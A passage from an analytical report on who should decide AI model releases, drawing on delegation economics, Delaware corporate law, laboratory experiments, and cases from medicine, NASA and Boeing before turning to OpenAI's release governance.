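They relate these to stages in American drug regulation, from the early years, when companies chose what evidence to present, to the period after 1962, when the regulator set standards before research began.

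If the product group decides when to stop testing, it tests until the board is just willing to approve. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a model starts with a 70 per cent chance of being safe and the board requires 80. If testing is free, the product group keeps going until the estimate reaches exactly 80 per cent or the model is clearly unsafe. The board then approves every safe model, but also 58 per cent of the unsafe ones. Because the board gains nothing on average from approving at exactly 80 per cent, the testing is worth nothing to it.

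An evaluator that can always ask for more tests will ask for too many. It benefits from each extra test and doesn't pay for it, so it keeps raising its standard, and the researcher abandons products that might have turned out well. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides are better off if the evaluator commits to a somewhat lower standard at the outset, because the researcher then persists for longer. The written capability thresholds that some AI developers publish could serve as this kind of commitment, if the developers keep to them.

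They also report McClellan's (2017) result that an evaluator that can adjust its standard in response to results does better by lowering it when the results are bad enough, to keep the researcher from giving up. For a dangerous AI model, this would mean relaxing the threshold because the model kept failing, which a safety-minded board may find hard to accept.

Henry and Ottaviani's case for giving the researcher authority when research is costly applies poorly to AI releases. A board pays for its own company's tests, so it has less reason than an outside regulator to demand too many, and it can finance further tests itself if a product group wants to stop. More importantly, their measure of welfare counts only the researcher and the evaluator. If an unsafe model would mostly harm people outside the company, approving too easily does more harm than their comparison includes, and the product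 group shouldn't decide when testing is finished.

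## Can a board bind itself not to overrule the team?

In Dessein's model, delegation beats advice only because the board can't overrule the team after seeing its choice. If a team with a bias of 0.2 chooses a release of 0.5, a board that is free to change the decision will cut it to 0.3. The team will expect this next time and exaggerate, as it does when it only gives advice, so delegation turns back into cheap talk. The board's average loss on the uniform scale then rises from 0.040 to 0.061, even though overruling the team looked like an improvement at the time.

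### Authority on loan

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top of the firm. On this view, a board that gives its safety team a decision can take it back at any time. The delegation can still last if it rests on a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they would lose more later by breaking it than they would gain now.

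Let *G* be what the board gains by overruling the team once, and *D* the average amount per release by which delegation beats advice. Let *δ* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the board gives to the next release compared with the current one. If the board overrules the team, the team stops believing the promise, and from then on the board gets only advice. The board therefore keeps its promise as long as

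*G* ≤ *δD*/(1 − *δ*),

where the right-hand side is the present value of all the later gains from delegation.

In the uniform example, a board that overrules an unsuspecting team removes the whole bias, so *G* is *b*². The condition then simplifies to *δ* being at least the loss from delegation divided by the loss from advice. The table applies this to the earlier loss formulas. Its last column shows, for a *δ* of 0.9, how important a single release can be, as a multiple of an ordinary release, before the board breaks its promise.

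| Bias *b* | Gain from overruling once | Gain per release from delegating | Lowest *δ* that sustains the promise | Largest release for which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 48 times ordinary |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.32 | 19 times ordinary |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.021 | 0.66 | 4.7 times ordinary |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.87 | 1.3 times ordinary |

A board can easily keep a promise not to overrule a team with a small bias, because it would gain little by overruling. Capping the team's choice also helps. At a bias of 0.2, a cap of 0.8 lowers the required *δ* from 0.66 to 0.56, because the board then has more to lose if the team goes back to only giving advice.

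Turnover among directors weakens the promise. If there is a one-in-five chance that new directors who don't feel bound by it will take over before the next release, *δ* falls from 0.9 to 0.72. At a bias of 0.2, the promise then fails for any release more than 1.3 times as important as usual.

### The launch that matters most

A major new model can easily matter more than five times as much as a routine update, so concern for its reputation is least likely to stop the board from overruling the team on the releases where a dispute would be most serious. Because the team can work this out too, it will treat its decisions on the largest launches as advice from the start, whatever the board has promised.

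A board that knows it would take the largest release decisions back from its safety team should say in advance that it will make those decisions itself. Making them then breaks no promise, and the team can still trust the board to let it decide the other releases.

The board's promise not to overrule the team is even weaker when the only choice is to release or not. In the earlier example, a model has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the team has a cautious bias of −0.5. When the team says "no", the model is still safe 73 per cent of the time. The board needs an 80 per cent chance of safety to release, so it does not want to overrule the team. But if the company badly needs this launch, so that a safe release is worth 2 to the board instead of 1 while the team values it as before, the board needs only a 67 per cent chance. It then wants to release the model despite the team's objection.

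In the basic yes-or-no model, overruling the team then does the board no later harm, because the board goes back to taking advice, which serves it as well as delegation. Only benefits that the model leaves out, such as a faster decision or a harder-working team, give the board a reason to keep its word. Staff resignations in protest could make overruling more harmful to the board, though it may find them easier to bear than a missed launch.

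Baker and colleagues also show that a boss's temptation to break the promise depends on what she knows. A board that knows only that the team said no has less reason to overrule it than a board that has heard the executives explain why they think the team is wrong. Directors could try to protect the promise by staying uninformed, but the law limits how uninformed they can be.

### What Delaware law lets a board give away

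Delaware law governs the boards of companies incorporated there, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A board can give nearly all of its powers to a committee, but only directors can sit on one, so a team of employees doesn't qualify. A committee can have just one member, though, and directors don't have to own shares. A company could put its head of safety on the board and make her the only member of a committee with power over releases, but the board could still dissolve that committee.

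A board may also delegate work to officers and employees who aren't directors. Laster (2024), writing as a judge of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, surveyed the cases in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. He concluded that directors violate section 141(a) when they delegate a core task and commit in advance to accept the result.

Limiting a delegate's discretion doesn't always make the delegation valid. In *Clarke*, a board let two officers decide whether to sell all the company's assets, and on what terms, provided the price exceeded a minimum. The court found the delegation invalid because what the officers thought best might not be what the board would have thought best. In *Field*, a board had an appraiser set the terms of a share exchange between a floor and a ceiling, and the court struck that down too. Economists would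 call both arrangements limited delegation.

Those boards had delegated decisions about the sale of a whole company's assets and the price of its shares. Officers approve ordinary products all the time, so a court would probably let a board give its safety team authority over releases, at least if the board could take that authority back. In another case Laster cites, a board had hired a firm to manage its company's investments but could cancel the contract at any time, and a legal challenge to the arrangement failed. So the board's power to take authority back, which undermines delegation in the economic models, is a large part of why delegation is lawful.

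The exact limit is uncertain. Laster struck down an agreement that required an investment bank's board to get its founder's consent before almost any important step. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in January 2026. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), it held that the shareholder had sued too late and didn't decide whether the agreement was valid. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that this defence applies only to voidable acts, which a court can set aside, and not to acts that are void from the start. A promise that goes too far might therefore survive for years if nobody challenges it promptly.

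### Paying to overrule

A board can also keep its power to overrule but agree to a penalty for using it. In *Grimes v. Donald*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1996, a chief executive's contract made him responsible for the company's general management. If he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could treat himself as dismissed and collect large payments, which Laster puts at up to $20 million. A shareholder argued that the directors had abdicated their duty to manage the company.

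The judges rejected the claim, reasoning that every business decision narrows later choices and that a board facing a financial penalty is usually still free to act. But the size of the penalty matters. In *Politan*, a more recent case that Laster describes, a chief executive could receive up to $1 billion if shareholders replaced two directors. The court let that challenge go forward because the threat of the payment might have kept the board from nominating new directors during a contest over its seats.

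A company could use the same device by agreeing to pay its head of safety a large severance if the board overruled her. But a penalty small enough for a court to accept may be too small to deter the board. If a launch were worth, hypothetically, $2 billion to the company, a $20 million payment would be 1 per cent of that and would hardly stop a board that wanted to go ahead. The payment would also reward the head of safety for provoking a dispute, which would bias her toward caution. Paying the money to an outside research fund would remove that incentive, but the penalty might still be too small.

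### Whether ignorance protects directors

Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. A director who can't interpret a test of deceptive behaviour may therefore rely on the safety team's account of it. She would have a weaker claim to this protection if she knew the team had been told what to write, since it would be hard to say she relied on the account in good faith.

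This protection does little for a board that arranges to receive no reports. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, a large American ice cream maker. Three people died (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*), and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued on the company's behalf, alleging that the directors had failed to oversee food safety. The trial court dismissed the suit, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it.

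According to JD Supra, Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on general operations and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical". Blue Bell also argued that it had complied with food regulations, but Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the judges didn't accept this as evidence of monitoring by the board. In 2021, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX. Both courts decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough to continue, not that the directors were liable.

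Whether directors might have to pay damages depends on which duty they breached. Delaware's guide to company law explains that a charter can free directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Courts treat a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty. A director who is honestly ignorant of a technical subject is therefore fairly safe, but one who chooses not to hear about a central risk could be liable.

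A board can delegate release decisions and still meet this duty, because the rulings don't require directors to approve every product. But it needs a reporting system that brings safety problems to the directors even when managers don't want to raise them, and it has to respond to serious warnings. What the board learns from these reports will sometimes make it want to overrule the team, and it can't ignore the reports to keep its promise not to.

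These suits also protect the company and its shareholders. If an unsafe model mostly harmed outsiders and hardly affected the company's value, the threat of a suit would do little to make directors careful.

### Making the authority harder to take back

A promise not to overrule the team is strongest in the charter, because section 141(a) expressly lets the charter give the board's powers to other people. Laster cites a case in which the Supreme Court upheld a charter provision that let a company's general counsel resolve board deadlocks. A charter could similarly give a safety officer the right to block a release. Removing that right would require a shareholder vote, so directors couldn't do it alone. Under the statute, the officer would also take on the duties that go with the power, and she might become more cautious if she thought she could be sued personally.

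A company could instead issue an outside body a single special share with the right to block certain releases. Laster mentions such a "golden share" as a lawful way to give a shareholder rights over a company, since its terms become part of the charter. This addresses Baker and colleagues' premise more directly than any internal rule, because the holder isn't the board's subordinate. But an outside body knows less than the safety team, so it would need the team's advice, and the original problem would return with the outside body receiving that advice instead of the board.

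A bylaw can make it harder for the board to overrule the team without forbidding it. Section 141(b) lets the bylaws require more than a simple majority for the board to act, so a company could require three-quarters of its directors to agree before releasing a model that the team had blocked. One or two sceptical directors could then prevent a hasty override. A legal challenge would also be less likely because the decision would stay with the board.

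A published policy is easier to adopt and to abandon. Laster describes how News Corp's board promised not to keep a takeover defence in place for more than a year without a shareholder vote, then kept one longer without a vote. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the shareholders' suit, but the Supreme Court later rejected part of its reasoning. A board can also use section 141(a) to escape its own promise. In *Chapin*, a foundation's trustees won a declaration that an agreement they had signed about their successors had never bound them. Companies don't need a court to escape most safety policies, because they can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause.

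When a board's promise not to overrule its safety team rests on reputation, disclosing every override strengthens it. The team will usually know when the board has overruled it, but future recruits, customers and regulators may not. If the company must publish each override with the board's reasons, their likely reaction gives the board another reason to keep its promise, and new directors inherit a record they have to defend. Disclosure probably raises fewer legal problems than a ban on overrides, because it leaves the board free to decide. It won't deter a board that thinks the public will applaud the launch.

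An agreement with a public authority, such as the attorneys general's terms for OpenAI's safety committee, lets that authority object when the board changes its mind. The cases in Laster's survey concern private arrangements, so they don't settle how a Delaware court would treat a promise made to a state. The authority can also agree to relax the terms, and its priorities may change after an election.

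None of these devices fully binds a board that can replace the people who hold the authority. A board that has promised never to overrule its head of safety can still dismiss her and appoint someone more agreeable. Protecting her job as well raises a problem under the same law. Laster notes that one court thought an agreement to employ an officer for life might violate section 141(a), though it didn't decide the point.

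### When the team is wrong or captured

A board that can't overrule its safety team also can't correct the team if it is mistaken, or if executives have chosen its leaders and controlled its budget so that it approves whatever they want.

Suppose the team's bias is 0.1 when the board makes a binding promise, but it might later rise to 0.5. While the bias stays at 0.1, delegation saves the board 0.021 per release compared with taking advice. If the team is captured, the bound board loses 0.25 per release, whereas a free board that noticed the change could ignore the team and lose 0.083. Binding itself is worthwhile only if the chance of capture is below about 11 per cent. If the board had promised to respect the team's decisions only up to a release of 0.9, the limit would rise to about 27 per cent. (These figures assume that a free board would notice the capture, which makes freedom look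 somewhat better than it is.)

An expiry date limits the damage a promise can do, but it works better for some promises than others. A charter provision can lapse after three years and bind the board fully until then. A promise that rests only on reputation gets weaker as its end approaches, because after the last release the board gains nothing from having kept its word. If the team foresees this, it has less reason to trust the promise at the second-to-last release, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release.

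The board could also bind itself not to release a model the team has blocked, while keeping its own right to block one the team has approved. If a captured team approved a dangerous launch, the board could still stop it. If the team became too cautious, the releases it wrongly blocked could usually go ahead later. This rule requires two approvals, which in the earlier example left the board slightly worse off than taking advice. Urgent security fixes need an exception, since blocking them may be unsafe.

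## What do experiments and other industries show?

The economic models assume that a board hands over a decision whenever that serves it better, and that a biased team slants its advice whenever it gains from it. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions because the researchers set the payoffs and know what each player ought to do. Drug makers, NASA and Boeing offer evidence from experts facing real dangers, but nobody can rerun their decisions under a different rule.

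### Why people keep decisions they should give away

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a computer game. The 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich. A principal and an agent see 35 cards face down. One is the principal's favourite, another is the agent's, and the rest are worth nothing. One more card is face up and is worth 10 points to each player. In each round, the principal first either keeps the right to choose a card or gives it to the agent, and can't take it back during that round. Both players can then pay to raise their own chance of seeing every card, and the player without the right to choose can recommend one.

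Each player earned 40 points from his or her own favourite card. The researchers varied what each earned from the other's favourite:

| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Best choice in theory | Rounds in which principals delegated | Principal's earnings, decision kept | Principal's earnings, decision delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
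| 20 | 20 | Keep | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Principals delegated more when the agent's aims were closer to their own, as the theory predicts. But in the last two rows they should have delegated every time, and they did so in only about four rounds out of ten. Those who delegated earned 30 and 45 per cent more than those who didn't. (They chose for themselves, so they may also have been better players.)

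Pessimism about the agents doesn't explain this. Fehr and colleagues asked the principals how hard they expected the agent to search. By those expectations, delegating would have earned the principal more in 68 per cent of the cases in the third row where the principal kept the decision, and in 92 per cent of those in the fourth. Inexperience explains only part of it. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, the delegation rate rose at first and then levelled off, averaging 56.5 per cent over the last 25 rounds.

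The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. Some delegated and found their own favourite card, but the agent picked a different one. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had received the same points without finding anything. Delegation was also significantly more common in a version where the principal never learned anything and so could not be overruled. If directors are similar, a board with an expert member may be less willing to delegate than a lay board, partly because the expert would have her own view and dislike being overruled.

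Other experiments support the idea that people value control for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to measure the value of the right to decide separately from its practical benefits, and found that the large majority of their subjects valued the right itself. Ferreira (2024), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, looked for the motive in France and Japan and found that self-reliance mattered, while a desire for power and a desire for independence from others had no significant effect in either country. The self-reliance finding suggests that a director might keep a decision simply because she would rather depend on her own judgement than on someone else's.

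People who are given the authority to decide may not want it. In *Delegation and motivation*, an experiment with 130 subjects, Angst and Borowiecki (2013) found that agents didn't favour delegation and saw the decision as a burden. A safety team might feel the same about a launch that could end in disaster.

A director who delegates a decision risks her reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, while a student in the Zurich game risked a few francs. She therefore has good reasons for caution that the game leaves out. But the experiments suggest that some reluctance to delegate would remain even without those reasons, so the fact that boards usually keep major decisions is weak evidence that they should.

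### Authority and effort

In the same game, people investigated harder when the decision was their own, and the difference was larger than the theory predicts. Players with authority searched more than was in their interest, while those without it searched too little. Depending on the version, between 30 and 50 per cent of the players without authority made no effort, although a small effort cost almost nothing.

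This is one reason principals earned so much more when they delegated. In the third row of the table, the theory predicted that delegation would raise the principal's earnings by 0.7 points, but the actual difference was 5.8. Principals who kept the decision earned less than predicted, partly because they searched more than was worthwhile and partly because their agents searched less, on average, than the theory predicts.

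The result agrees with the bank-lending studies, and here the researchers had the advantage of observing effort directly. However, Angst and Borowiecki found no support for the idea that people work harder after being given a choice. Safety work may also be less tedious than searching for a coloured card. A researcher who believes that a model could hurt people has a reason to keep testing it even if the board has the last word, though that may no longer be true after the board has repeatedly ignored her.

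### How honest is advice?

In the Zurich game, both players had to search for information. In other experiments, the agent has the facts from the start, and the principal chooses whether to hear his advice or let him decide. Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, used two such games. In one, the agent had every reason to be honest, delegation would have been a mistake, and principals almost always kept the decision. In the other, advice was worthless in theory and the principal should have delegated. Principals chose delegation significantly more often than advice, but a substantial minority kept the decision.

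The minority of principals who kept the decision had some justification, because some agents passed on useful information even though they had a reason not to. Lai and Lim conclude that these principals expected their agents to be less than fully strategic, and that the agents behaved as expected. People may therefore delegate less than they should in theory because they like control, or because they correctly expect better advice than the theory predicts.

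Principals in these games had to delegate everything or nothing. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, point out that delegation would have worked as well as advice in the game where it was a mistake, if the principal could have ruled out one harmful option. Their experiment, which they extended for their 2026 paper, lets the principal do this. It is the game with projects A, B and C described at the start. In Amsterdam, 230 people played it in 2014 and 236 in a later wave.

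The worker and manager want the same project in three of the four possible situations and different projects in the fourth. The researchers set the chance of disagreement at 25, 40 or 60 per cent. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects at 25 per cent, rule out project C at 40 per cent, and allow only project A at 60 per cent, which leaves the worker nothing to decide.

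| | 25% chance of a clash | 40% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often managers delegated | 37% | 35% | 29% |
| Projects allowed when they did, out of three | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| How often an advising worker was open about a clash | 2% | 7% | 12% |

Managers tightened the limits as a clash became more likely, much as the theory predicts. They delegated slightly less often, but the fall was not statistically significant. The theory predicts no clear trend in delegation, because in this game managers often do as well by delegating within well-chosen limits as by keeping the decision and getting good advice.

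The option of setting limits made managers much more willing to delegate. In the second wave, they also played rounds without that option, where they could either let the worker choose from every project or not delegate. The delegation rate in those rounds fell from 35 to 15 per cent when the chance of a clash was 40 per cent, and from 29 to 6 per cent when it was 60 per cent. A board that would never hand over a whole release decision might accept a cap on what its safety team can approve.

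People may resent limits. Workers barred from C had a good opportunity for revenge in the experiment, because they sometimes had to choose between a project that gave both sides a little and one that gave both nothing. They chose the project that gave both nothing in only 3 to 10 per cent of those cases.

Workers who gave advice told the truth almost every time they wanted the same project as the manager, and lied almost every time they didn't. Overall, their messages still conveyed more information than the simplest equilibria predict. When the chance of a clash was 60 per cent, managers should have ignored the messages and always chosen A, but many followed them and earned less than they would have by always choosing A. Advice served managers significantly better than delegation did at 40 per cent, but the two did not differ significantly at 25 or 60 per cent.

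Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a few trusting managers may explain why the messages were so informative. If more than one manager in ten takes every message literally, a worker whose interests agree with the manager's always gains by telling the truth. This resembles Ottaviani's argument about credulous boards. The explanation is tentative because the 2016 version of the paper concluded that neither trusting managers nor honest workers seemed responsible, and a separate test of each person's trust and honesty did little to predict how they played.

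In that separate test, a third of the workers always told the truth, even though lying would have earned them more. Yet hardly anyone in the main game admitted to a clash. People who refuse to lie for money in one setting may lie for it in another, perhaps because a slanted recommendation to a colleague doesn't feel like a lie.

The wording of the question also made some difference. When the chance of a clash was 40 per cent, workers who could only state facts were truthful about a clash in 15.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent for workers who could only recommend a project. At 60 per cent, the difference was smaller and not significant. Brandts and Cooper (2025) studied managers who had to coordinate several agents, and found that agents rarely lied when everyone could chat freely. Both results suggest that directors should ask their safety team what it found before asking what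 it recommends, and should talk to the team instead of only reading its report.

The players in these experiments knew each other's payoffs and saw the result of every round within minutes. A safety team and its board know much less about each other's aims, and they may wait years to find out who was right.

### Who delegates inside firms

Surveys of real companies show which managers delegate, but not what each manager should have done. In one of several surveys that Malenko summarises, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015) asked top executives how they made financial decisions. Executives with a finance background or a long tenure delegated less, and executives in general delegated more when a decision depended on information from inside the firm.

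Acemoglu and co-authors (2007) measured how much public information existed about a firm's technology to estimate how much its bosses could know without asking their managers. Firms delegated more when public information was scarce. In another study that Malenko describes, Lo and co-authors (2016) found that sales agents had more freedom to set prices when their managers thought they were skilled.

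These patterns fit the theory's claim that decisions should go to whoever knows more. By the same reasoning, a lay board overseeing a new and secretive technology should delegate a lot. But none of the three findings shows whether firms did better because they delegated. They also provide little evidence about bias, which is harder to observe than knowledge. An executive with a finance background might keep decisions because she makes them well or because she enjoys making them, and the experiments in Zurich are a reason not to rule out the second explanation.

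As of 2023, Malenko knew of no study that examined who decides on timing. The surprising result that a board should keep control of the launch date when its team is cautious therefore rests on theory alone.

### The Qualified Person in European medicine

European law requires drug makers to give an expert the kind of authority that a board might give its head of safety. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, on medicines for human use, a manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, someone with a scientific degree and practical experience in testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation (the regulator's approval of the product), and an executive without the qualifications can't sign instead.

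The board didn't choose this arrangement and can't cancel it, which solves much of the commitment problem. But the Qualified Person usually works for the company and depends on it for a salary, so there is still some pressure to approve. The directive counters this pressure by requiring the company to let the Qualified Person work in complete independence and to inform the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. National authorities can also discipline a Qualified Person who neglects the job. But the directive doesn't forbid the company to dismiss a Qualified Person, so protection against dismissal depends mostly on national employment law.

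The Qualified Person's decision is also much narrower than a decision about an AI release. Regulators have already judged whether the medicine's benefits justify its risks, so the Qualified Person decides only whether one batch matches a written standard. Another chemist could repeat most of the tests. Rejecting a batch costs the company some money and may cause a shortage, but the company can still release the next batch.

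The contamination of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, exposed a limit of this approach. In 2018, European regulators recalled many valsartan products because the active ingredient from a Chinese supplier contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The contamination had probably begun when the supplier changed its manufacturing process in 2012, but batches passed for years because the standard tests didn't cover NDMA. The European Medicines Agency estimated that the contamination might cause one extra cancer for every 5,000 people who took the highest dose daily for seven years. No patient could have traced a cancer to the pills, and the Qualified Persons who certified the batches had no reason to suspect a problem.

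An expert with the right to stop a release can therefore enforce an existing standard, but that right doesn't help find dangers the standard omits. Existing standards may omit many of the dangers of a new AI model. It is also hard to know how many bad batches the rule has stopped. American law gives similar authority to a quality unit within each company instead of a named individual, but the two systems differ in so many other ways that comparing their recalls wouldn't show which is better.

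### NASA before and after its accidents

The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). They feared that the cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. The seals failed, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

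The NASA officials who made the final decision hadn't heard about the engineers' original recommendation. They kept the right to decide, but they relied on advice that had passed through people with a strong reason to launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer. This made Thiokol's managers poor intermediaries in Dessein's sense, since they probably favored launching more than the top officials would have with the same facts.

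The engineers' evidence was also suggestive but not conclusive. They had records of seal damage on earlier flights, including a cold one, but seals had been damaged on a warm flight too. Because the evidence was so ambiguous, the outcome depended almost entirely on which side had to prove its case. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he and his colleagues had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

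A veto would have let the engineers save the crew by delaying the launch until the weather was warmer. But the shuttle had already flown successfully 24 times, several times with damaged seals, and nobody can know how many of those flights the engineers would have stopped if they had always had a veto.

They also had little protection. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation, lost his position after he testified about that evening. The company reinstated him under pressure from Congress.

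In 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth, killing seven more people. Insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for making its safety staff depend on the shuttle programme for funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

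The board of inquiry proposed giving this authority only part of the launch decision. The authority would own the technical requirements, be the only body that could grant exceptions to them, and verify independently that the shuttle was ready. Managers would still have run the programme, but they could no longer have exempted themselves from a requirement. An AI company could copy this by letting executives propose launches but allowing only the safety team to waive a required test.

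Dissent didn't always prevail after the reforms. In 2006, NASA's chief safety officer and chief engineer both recorded a "no-go" for a flight of the shuttle *Discovery*, again because of foam. Michael Griffin, the head of the agency, launched anyway. The two men didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because risky flights usually succeed. But Griffin knew that his experts objected and why, unlike the officials who approved the *Challenger* launch in 1986.

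A shuttle accident is immediate and public, and investigators can usually find the part that failed. Harm from an AI model may be spread over many users and hard to trace to the model, so a company may never get the kind of report that forced NASA to change.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's agents

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to inspect every detail of every aircraft, so for decades it has let some employees of manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Under the system in force when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing chose, paid and managed the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA.

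The FAA delegated certification authority to some Boeing employees, whose employer badly wanted approval. In a 2016 Boeing survey that investigators for the House transportation committee later obtained, 39 per cent of responding employees with this authority perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's 2020 report also describes a simulator test of new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he judged that the result could be catastrophic. Boeing employees with certification authority knew about the test but didn't tell the FAA.

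That software relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the sensor readings went wrong, and 346 people died. (Shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors arose from the same crashes.)

The case fits the theory that dangerous decisions shouldn't be delegated to a team that leans toward release. It is weaker evidence that the FAA would have caught the problem if it had kept every decision itself. The agency didn't fully understand what the software could do, so its own engineers might have approved the design too. The FAA also delegated decisions this way throughout a long period in which American air travel became extremely safe.

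Congress kept the system and tried to change the agents' incentives. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee a maker of large aircraft picks for this work. It allows penalties for supervisors who interfere with them and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. The FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical design features. This keeps the most uncertain judgement with the regulator and lets the company do the more routine work that follows.

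These changes didn't remove the pressure entirely. An expert panel required by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. The FAA can also take authority back, as it did when it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some again, in alternate weeks, which allows the agency to compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

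A board should be careful about applying the Boeing case to itself. The FAA is a public body that relied on Boeing's employees, while a safety team works for the same company as the board. The case is more like a government letting an AI company's own staff certify its models. It is still relevant to a board whose product executives control the safety team's pay.

### The delays that nobody investigates

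People remember NASA and Boeing because of accidents. After an accident, investigators look for warnings and usually find some. Commissions don't investigate launches that engineers delayed for no good reason, and often nobody can tell that the reason was bad. The record therefore makes experts look more reliable than they are and the people who overruled them more foolish.

Suppose engineers object to 10 launches out of 100, managers overrule them every time, and two of the 10 launches end in disaster. Inquiries will find that the engineers were right about those two, but nobody will investigate the other eight, where the engineers were wrong.

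Whether the engineers should have had a veto depends on how much worse a disaster is than a needless delay. If it is nine times as bad, a veto avoids a loss of 18 and causes a loss of 8, so it is well worth having. If it is only three times as bad, a veto avoids a loss of 6 and still causes a loss of 8. For a space shuttle or an airliner, the ratio is surely far above nine, and the engineers should have a veto even if they're usually wrong. For a minor update to a chatbot, the ratio might not be that high.

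Accident reports aren't enough for this calculation because they leave out the eight objections to launches that went well. An organisation would have to record every objection, including those that delayed a launch, before it knew the outcome. Even then, the record would provide little information about releases that never happened.

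## Who decides on releases at AI developers?

At the big AI developers, boards have delegated most release decisions to executives who are also responsible for growth. Safety teams advise those executives, but as far as the published policies show, none of the five developers discussed here has given its safety team the right to decide.

### Advisers, executives and directors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides on releases. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company receives one report on what a new model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

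The group decides a few matters itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second power could matter a lot, because a model outside the framework doesn't need a recommendation.

OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That makes sense if the group tends to be too cautious. But if its members already favor release, as leaders of a company with products to launch might, the instruction strengthens that preference.

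Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive details. Leaders therefore can't count on hiding that they rejected a recommendation, which should make them somewhat more reluctant to reject one.

In 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent and gave it, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders brief the committee on the evaluations for major releases, so the directors may learn about a model mainly from the people whose decision they are reviewing.

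### What the attorneys general added

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated mission alongside profit. Its parent is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change, on terms that strengthened OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee remains part of the Foundation's board and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board only as an observer. On safety and security, the company's directors have to consider the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.

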